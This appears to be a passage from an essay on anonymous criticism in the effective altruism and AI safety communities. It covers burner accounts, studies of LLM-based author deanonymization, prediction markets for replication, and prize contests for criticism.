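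One commenter believed that Omega was acting in good faith but could not give much weight to its claim that Conjecture had harmed relations with British policymakers, because the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. Another thought that advising people not to work somewhere required very strong evidence. A third pointed out that people publicly recommend employers on almost no evidence and nobody minds. The second commenter came to think that Omega's advice was justified but should have been worded more softly.

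### Asking critics to disclose their interests

Omega had warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. In a reply on the EA Forum, another user still demanded that Omega immediately disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The user argued that people have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous attacks on an organisation's character are easy to abuse. A rival lab, a rejected applicant or a dismissed employee could write something that looked like Omega's posts.

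The user made this argument from a throwaway account. A commenter noted this and said that if people needed anonymity even to criticise Omega, the fear of speaking openly was greater than expected, which seemed to justify Omega's choice. The user saw no inconsistency, because they had never opposed anonymity itself, and offered to be verified if the community created a procedure for it. The post ended with a score of −25.

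The irony is real, but it is weaker evidence than the commenter thought. The throwaway account shows that its owner expected some unpleasant consequence, which might have been no worse than embarrassment. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, an EA Forum thread from February 2023, a commenter suggested that people exaggerate the fear of professional retaliation because staying anonymous to protect a career gets sympathy, while doing so to avoid funny looks seems cowardly.

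Another participant in that thread suspected a self-reinforcing cycle in which a few people say that criticism has hurt them, others then post anonymously, and their anonymity makes the danger look greater, so still more people hide their names. Several participants had reassuring experiences. One had criticised more than ten organisations and thought it had helped on balance. Another said that the think tank Rethink Priorities ignored applicants' forum history when hiring, and that several of the forum's highest-karma users worked there. But these people had all prospered, and other participants gave reasons for caution, including a plan, since dropped, to rate applicants to effective altruism conferences, which reportedly gave high scores to people working on AI and low scores to people working on global poverty.

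Full disclosure would have defeated the purpose of Omega's anonymity. Suppose 400 people fit the description "technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience". If a fifth of them share the critic's main funder, and one in 20 of those works for the critic's employer, the number who fit all three facts is

400 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 4.

Anyone who knew the four could probably guess the rest.

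The user who attacked Omega proposed a better solution, a small panel of trusted people from different organisations who would check anonymous critics' credentials and interests. The panel could confirm, for example, that a critic had worked in the field for four years and had never applied for a job at the organisation they criticised, without naming the critic. It could also check that three complaints came from three different people. Critics would have to trust the panel not to identify them, which would be difficult because its members would probably know somebody at the organisation being criticised. A panel from outside AI safety would be safer but might not understand which conflicts of interest mattered.

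### What an unnamed critic gives up

Named critics risk their reputations if they make a false accusation, which gives readers a reason to believe them. Suppose readers start out thinking that an accusation has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that a named insider would be ten times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. Hearing it from that insider should raise their estimate to

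(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

An anonymous writer has less to lose from being wrong, so the ratio might be only three, which would raise the estimate to about 0.43. The accusation is then much weaker evidence, but it is still worth hearing if the insider would otherwise have said nothing. Anonymity matters less when readers can check a claim, which is why Omega needed to sign its account of Conjecture's private dealings but not its point about Redwood's funding.

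Anonymous critics also get no credit for being right. They cannot mention the work in a job application, and nobody will seek their opinion next time. Anonymity may therefore encourage fewer objections than one might expect, because critics weigh what they could gain by speaking against what they could lose, and hiding their names reduces both. Anonymity helps most when critics care more about the result than the credit.

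Omega's non-technical author said that the Conjecture post had taken many weekends, and that answering comments took several more hours in the week it appeared. Anonymity protected the author's career, but the author still found it hard to read suggestions that the pair were being deceptive, and thought people might have phrased their comments differently if they had known who they were addressing.

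A lasting pseudonym avoids some of these problems. Readers of titotal, for example, can judge how careful the writer is from years of earlier posts. Commenters in the thread on burner accounts also distinguished lasting pseudonyms from throwaway accounts, and one had no problem with consistent pseudonyms but disliked throwaways that appear with a complaint and then vanish. A pseudonym can lose its reputation, so its owner has a reason to be accurate. But readers still can't tell from a pseudonym whether its owner has conflicts of interest, and one person can use several.

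### How secure anonymity is now

People who review or criticise anonymously depend on others to keep their names secret, sometimes for years. On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, learned that a bug in OpenReview, the reviewing platform UAI had used for its experiment, was exposing the names of authors and reviewers. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but somebody had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, or 45 per cent of the conference's papers.

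After the leak, according to ICLR (2025), somebody posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers received reports that people might have known about the bug since 11 November. The organisers stopped the discussions, restored every review to its earlier state, assigned new people to oversee the papers and banned the person who had spread the names. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* says the leak exposed people at many AI conferences and warns against retaliation of any kind.

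The leak shows that some people will pressure reviewers when they learn their names. It does not show that AI safety researchers would do so, since the pressure came from authors and outsiders with an interest in papers at a huge and competitive conference. But the reviewers had criticised work on the understanding that they would stay anonymous, and they could not regain their anonymity afterwards.

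A critic's writing can also reveal who they are. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested this with her own writing for an article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft, while two competing models guessed other writers. Claude also recognised as hers a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

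Piper has published an unusual amount under her own name. The model failed to identify friends of hers who had published less, although it sometimes named other members of their social circle. This is a concern in a close-knit field, where the model could wrongly name a critic's friend or office mate. Piper also found that the model's explanations of its guesses were often nonsense, so anyone who relied on them might confidently accuse an innocent person.

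Others got mixed results. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers reproduced the finding with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is a weak test because the book may have been in the model's training data. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, Jeff Kaufman, another prolific writer, found that models could not identify him from his college application drafts from 2003. In *claude knows who you are*, a writer who claims to be one of the internet's most minor personalities was alarmed that the model identified him too.

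Larger studies suggest that the danger is general. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, after removing the obvious identifying details. The system correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), and about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

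Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The system also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that had been partly redacted to protect them, though nobody could confirm every match. In a harder test, linking the same person's comments across different film discussion groups, it found only 2.8 per cent of people when 99 per cent of its matches had to be correct.

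A critic who keeps the same pseudonym gains credibility with each post but also becomes easier to identify. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites a Reddit experiment in which a program's top eight guesses included the true author 2 per cent of the time when it had one comment to work from, and 93 per cent of the time when it had 16.

Peer reviewers may also be identifiable from their writing, even if nobody leaks their names. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writer of a private peer review 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 78 per cent for public reviews from the Nature family of journals, perhaps because their reviewers tend to have published more. The result for private reviews is more worrying because their authorship had never been public,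 so the model could not have memorised it.

Anonymous authors face a similar problem. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, one of whom was correct. The better model put the right person first 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for 20 graduate researchers. The human figure is oddly low, since random guessing would have scored 20 per cent, so it is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance. Real reviewers are not given a list of five names, though in a small subfield they could often write one. Gloire and Mitra found little difference between junior and senior authors.

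AI can also help writers stay anonymous. In the study of peer reviews, models could name the human author of only 1 to 4 per cent of public reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written. A critic could have a model rewrite a draft in another style. Kaufman suggests that everyone ask for Kelsey Piper's, which would also help hide her own anonymous writing. But a new style does not hide what the critic knows. An objection that mentions a failed experiment or a conversation at lunch may narrow the possible writers to six people, and removing those details would make it vaguer and harder to check.

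Critics also have to consider future models, which may be better at identifying anonymous authors. Someone who posted anonymously in 2023 was relying on tools staying as weak as they were then, and copies of old posts can't be recalled. A student who expects to seek jobs in AI safety over the next ten years should probably assume that any long anonymous critique could one day be traced to them. A critic with a short objection about a mistake in a proof or a model may be safer giving it to a named researcher, who can check it and publish it as their own. That researcher would take on the risk and most of the credit, but readers would have someone to question.

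## Prediction markets, bets and prizes for criticism

Critics who hide their names avoid punishment but also give up any reward for being right. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, suggested a way to pay them. He complained that academics get jobs and grants by telling stories that other insiders like, whether or not their ideas later prove correct. He wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions, in what people now call prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price shows roughly how likely they think the event is.

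### Betting on an unpopular idea

Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Other scientists considered it impossible, and Wegener died an intellectual outcast in 1930, three decades before scientists began to take it seriously. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's peers found the theory plausible but thought saying so would harm their careers.

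With a market, Wegener could have offered to bet a small sum at odds that gave his theory a 20 per cent chance, and a panel of geologists could have settled the bet a century later. Hanson wrote that the theory's opponents "could not suppress Wegener merely by silence or ridicule", because they would have had to accept that figure or risk enough money to lower it.

Betting could also let people disagree without publishing anything. Hanson imagines a food company that bets heavily on its own product to hide evidence that the product is dangerous, while employees who know of the danger bet against it anonymously. A researcher at an AI company who doubted one of its published results could bet against that result in the same way, unless their contract forbade it.

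Hanson's scheme would let anonymous critics claim credit later. When they place a bet, traders could commit to reveal their names on a fixed date. Because they commit before they know the result, they can't reveal only the bets they won. A junior researcher could stay anonymous for three years and then show employers an honest record.

### What a trade can win or lose

In a small field, someone who wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. Hanson later proposed a computer program that always offers to trade. As he explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), his method works with many traders or very few. In its logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price receives

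b × ln(new price / old price) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − new price) / (1 − old price)) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose a market lets people bet on whether independent researchers will fail to reproduce a famous laboratory's result. The price is 0.2, meaning a 20 per cent chance of failure, and b is $100. A student who has noticed a problem in the paper moves the price to 0.5. If the result fails to reproduce, she gains 100 × ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about $92. If it reproduces, she loses about $47, because 100 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) ≈ −47. The head of the laboratory would win or lose the same amounts on the same trade.

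The student's trade is worth making if she thinks the chance of failure is above 47 / (92 + 47), or about 34 per cent. If she believes it is 50 per cent, her expected gain is about $22. If she exaggerated by moving the price to 0.8, her expected gain would fall to zero. A defender of the laboratory who wants to push the price back to 0.2 has to risk $92 to win $47.

The sponsor also knows the maximum cost in advance. Each trader's payoff depends on the ratio of two prices, so the intermediate prices cancel when the payoffs are added. A market that opens at 0.2 can cost the sponsor at most about $161 if the event happens and $22 if it does not, however many people trade. Hanson says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that groups cost the sponsor no more than individuals do.

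Still, the student needs $47 that she can afford to lose, and a rich trader can move more prices than she can. Hanson replied that rich people who bet carelessly will lose their money. A simpler answer is for the sponsor to give every trader the same starting stake.

### Markets on whether studies replicate

The best evidence on such markets comes from the social sciences, where researchers have bet on whether published findings would replicate. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), which quotes the journalist Ed Yong, the economist Anna Dreber had the idea when she was wondering how good her instincts were about a psychology study she doubted, and her friend Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper.

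In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues combined four projects of this kind. Participants first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded for about two weeks with tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. In the table, a forecast is right if it put the chance of replication at 50 per cent or more and the finding replicated, or below 50 per cent and it did not.

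| Findings tested | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, tested in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

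The overall gap between 73 and 66 per cent could easily be due to chance. A finer measure is how far each forecast was from the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.38 for the markets and 0.42 for the surveys, a small but statistically significant difference.

Markets were most useful for identifying weak findings. Market prices gave 31 of the 103 findings less than an even chance of replicating, and 28 of those failed. About a third of the findings with better than even odds also failed. In economics, the markets were right no more often than someone who assumed every finding would replicate.

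A much simpler method might have worked as well. Gordon and colleagues also looked at the original studies' p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74 per cent of the time, and the others 28 per cent. Those rates imply that someone who predicted replication only for the first group would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, the same as the markets.

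*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), used a market to decide which studies to check. The team gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others chosen at random. The random choices gave traders a reason to bet honestly on studies with mid-range prices. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. But the traders' survey answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices.

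Experts also forecast replications in SCORE, an American project in which 865 researchers tested the credibility of social and behavioural science. About half of the studies replicated, and PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes the experts as "reasonably accurate" at forecasting which ones would.

The surveys' success matters as much as the markets' for the problem of status, because a survey can be anonymous and count each answer equally, and nobody risks any money. A funder that wanted to know which alignment results researchers privately doubt could get most of a market's benefit by asking them in confidence. A market, however, pays knowledgeable people to take part and keeps a record of who was right.

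### Which AI safety objections fit a bet

Experiments on AI models are the easiest subject for a first prediction market. Somebody would have to replicate the experiments, and Navaie found no independent replications cited in ten alignment papers. Holzmeister's design would limit the cost, since a funder could open markets on 40 papers and pay to replicate only a dozen. Low prices would also show which results researchers distrust, even if nobody had dared to say so.

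Conceptual objections are hard to settle through bets or prediction markets. Dan Hendrycks believes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability is misguided, but no experiment can settle whether he is right. People could bet on a narrower question, such as whether a certain technique will find a hidden goal in a test model by 2028, but a critic could lose that bet and still be right about the research agenda.

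The alternative is to have experts rule on the broad question. Hanson thought bets on science could work because opinions usually converge as evidence builds up, and he expected more trouble with morality and the nature of consciousness. Safety researchers barely agreed on which of two proposals was better when Baig and colleagues asked them, so traders might mostly be guessing at the judges' tastes. If the judges were famous researchers, the market would pay people for predicting what famous researchers will say. Hanson suggested using randomly chosen jurors with no stake in the question, who would hear evidence from both sides. That would avoid deference to famous researchers, but it would be expensive for a dispute about neural networks.

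Bets on catastrophe have a worse problem, because nobody can collect the winnings. If the market with a price of 0.2 were about human extinction, a trader who thought extinction was 50 per cent likely would gain $92 if humanity died out, when nobody could spend it, and lose $47 if humanity survived. Someone who pushed the price down to 0.01 would gain about $21 if humanity survived and never have to pay if it did not. The price would therefore sink towards zero whatever traders believed, and a careless reader would take this as proof that the danger was small. Hanson noticed the problem in 1990, when he predicted that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying most of civilisation.

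Two people can bet on whether the world will end if the sceptic pays in advance. The sceptic gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if the world still exists. If both could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, the deal suits a pessimist who puts the chance of doom above about 19 per cent and a sceptic who puts it below that. But the sceptic must trust the pessimist to pay up a decade later, which is easier between two well-known people with reputations to protect than with a student or a stranger.

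Long waits also discourage ordinary bets. In ten years at 5 per cent, the student's $47 would have grown to about $77 if she had invested it. She would therefore have to be about 55 per cent sure of her objection, rather than 34 per cent, for the bet to be worthwhile. Hanson proposed holding the stakes in company shares so that they would keep earning. He also conceded that someone could hold a price at the wrong level in the hope that opponents would give up first.

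Traders may also defer to a famous forecaster. If the forecaster announces a probability of 20 per cent, the price may settle there, and it will look like the judgement of a crowd. Hanson's answer was that traders can profit by correcting a mistaken price. This incentive should help when a question settles within months, but even then traders can share a bias that it does not remove. In the replication markets, the average price implied that 63 per cent of findings would replicate, but only 49 per cent did.

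Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse, they would have less reason to save and interest rates would be higher. Rates were low, so they concluded that either financial markets were wrong or such AI was decades away. One commenter replied that many people with a lot of money at stake could be wrong, but that their opinion was still evidence. AI has since advanced so quickly that the markets now look mistaken. This is a warning about relying on bets, because people with money at stake ignored a possibility that a small and unusual community took seriously. Hanson hoped betting would cure a similar failure.

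When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced the winners of an essay contest on AI risk in 2023, a forum user opened six prediction markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders bet on whether the user would look back on reviewing each winning essay as time well spent, so they were predicting one reader's opinion rather than whether the essays were right.

### The 2022 contest for criticism

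Prizes avoid many of these difficulties because judges can reward an argument about anything, without waiting for events to settle it. In *Announcing a contest* (2022), Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad offered at least $100,000 for criticism of the effective altruism movement's ideas, organisations or practices. They wrote that good criticism is often thankless work, and that they feared a "culture of over-deference" as the movement grew. Anyone could enter, under a pseudonym if they liked, and nominating someone else's work could earn a small bounty.

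The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two posts on the cost-effectiveness models of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. Bates described himself as a relative outsider. He entered under the name Froolow, and the judges did not learn his real name until after scoring. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of "biological anchors", a well-known method for forecasting when AI will match humans.

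Several prizes went to critics of powerful organisations. Two anonymous writers won $5,000 each, one for a long list of failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped to run the contest. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also won $5,000, for arguing that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants on criminal justice had done less good than its other giving. These awards suggest that the movement does not only tolerate criticism of unimportant things.

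The judges' most obvious miss was the pseudonymous essay about Sam Bankman-Fried's money, which also funded the prizes through the FTX Future Fund. One judge listed the essay among entries that deserved attention but had not won, while being unsure about it and disagreeing with some of its claims.

Changes of mind are easier to find on narrow points than on broad ones. Joel McGuire and two colleagues received $1,000 for showing that GiveWell's estimate for treating intestinal worms took too little account of how the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. On AI, one judge reported becoming less convinced by part of the biological anchors method. The contest also brought attention to work that few people had seen. Lin had not posted her review on LessWrong or the EA Forum until a reader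 suggested it.

### Insiders as judges

Four of the 13 original judges were staff or board members of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the others, including a senior employee of Open Philanthropy, also had ties to the movement. Aaron Gertler, who had searched for proven cases of retaliation against critics and found none, joined the panel later.

The organisers promised in advance that judges would not mark down entries for criticising the judges' employers, and that judges with a conflict of interest would step aside. Entrants could ask for particular judges to be excluded. At least two people would read each entry. Nobody could veto a winner, because the organisers did not want to favour essays that offended no one. Several judges did step aside from entries about their own organisations.

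These rules address loyalty to an employer but not beliefs that all the judges share. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* examined what the announcement implied about which entries the judges would reward. The published criteria favoured work that was focused, aware of existing replies and likely to lead to a specific action. These criteria are reasonable, but they make it harder for somebody who thinks the whole project is mistaken to win. One judge suspected that entries that questioned the movement's foundations were less likely to make clear recommendations, because few people have time to do both.

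The panel gave that essay an honourable mention worth $1,000. The organisers said that every judge had a conflict of interest in assessing it and that many of them disagreed with its claims. Another judge, who described themselves as politically left-leaning, broadly agreed with it and thought that important kinds of criticism were missing from the contest. This judge quoted a suggestion by Michael Nielsen, a scientist and one of the prizewinners, for a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Comparing the two panels' choices would show how much the judges' assumptions had affected the results.

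A judge who read 170 entries gave some support to the merit view, reporting that most entrants made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. The judge noted that this could mean that the movement ignores its critics, that critics do not read one another, or that only a limited number of criticisms exist.

### Paying to change a funder's mind

The FTX Future Fund then offered prizes based on how far an argument changed the fund's own probability estimates. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Beckstead, MacAskill and colleagues estimated that if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, there was a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI with disastrous results. An argument that lowered this estimate to 7 per cent or raised it to 35 per cent would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent would earn $1.5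 million.

Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to recognise that the spending was a mistake. So they planned a second jury of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, chosen by an outside company. If the jury thought the fund had wrongly rejected an entry, it could award its own prizes, including at least $200,000 for an entry that deserved one of the largest prizes. This was a stronger safeguard than asking judges to step aside, but it was never tested. FTX filed for bankruptcy within two months, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

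He directed entrants to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Schukraft reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Halperin and his co-authors for the essay on interest rates and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its alignment. Bates won again, receiving $25,000 for a paper on uncertainty in estimates of AI risk.

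Open Philanthropy paid well for disagreement, and its own employees judged the entries. Schukraft was asked whether the contest had changed the judges' minds and said the entries had not moved their views "a ton". He added that the winners were unsurprisingly less worried about AI than the judges, since the contest was looking for the best challenges to the judges' views. The small effect could mean that the judges were hard to persuade or that the essays weren't very persuasive.

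Many readers on the EA Forum leaned towards the second explanation. Several thought the interest-rate essay had an obvious rebuttal and were surprised that it had won. The main complaint in this case was that the insiders had been too generous to sceptics.

One commenter worried that people might add the winning essays to reading lists because of the prize, given Open Philanthropy's high status. Schukraft had warned in the announcement against reading the choices as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, and had said that the judges disagreed with some of the winning arguments, but did not identify which arguments they had found convincing. Another commenter thought that, without that information, nobody would know what to do with the results. Publishing each judge's probabilities before and after reading the essays, as the Future Fund's design implied, would have helped.

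Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Superforecasters and subject experts had debated the risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. At the end, the typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the typical AI expert at 3 per cent. The institute already had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it in December 2022, though none of that money paid for the tournament.

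A junior researcher who spends a month on a contest essay takes a financial risk as well as a social one. The average entry earned about $350 in 2022 and $1,700 in 2023, and most earned nothing. A funder could reduce the financial risk by paying for promising critiques in advance, which the organisers of the 2022 contest offered to consider.

Judges also have to choose winners before they know who was right. One reader's list of overlooked work from 2023 included an essay by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which argued that AI would arrive sooner than the biological anchors method implied. The essay won no prize and had attracted only one comment. Forecasts have since moved toward Hobbhahn's view, so a bet on it would have gained value.
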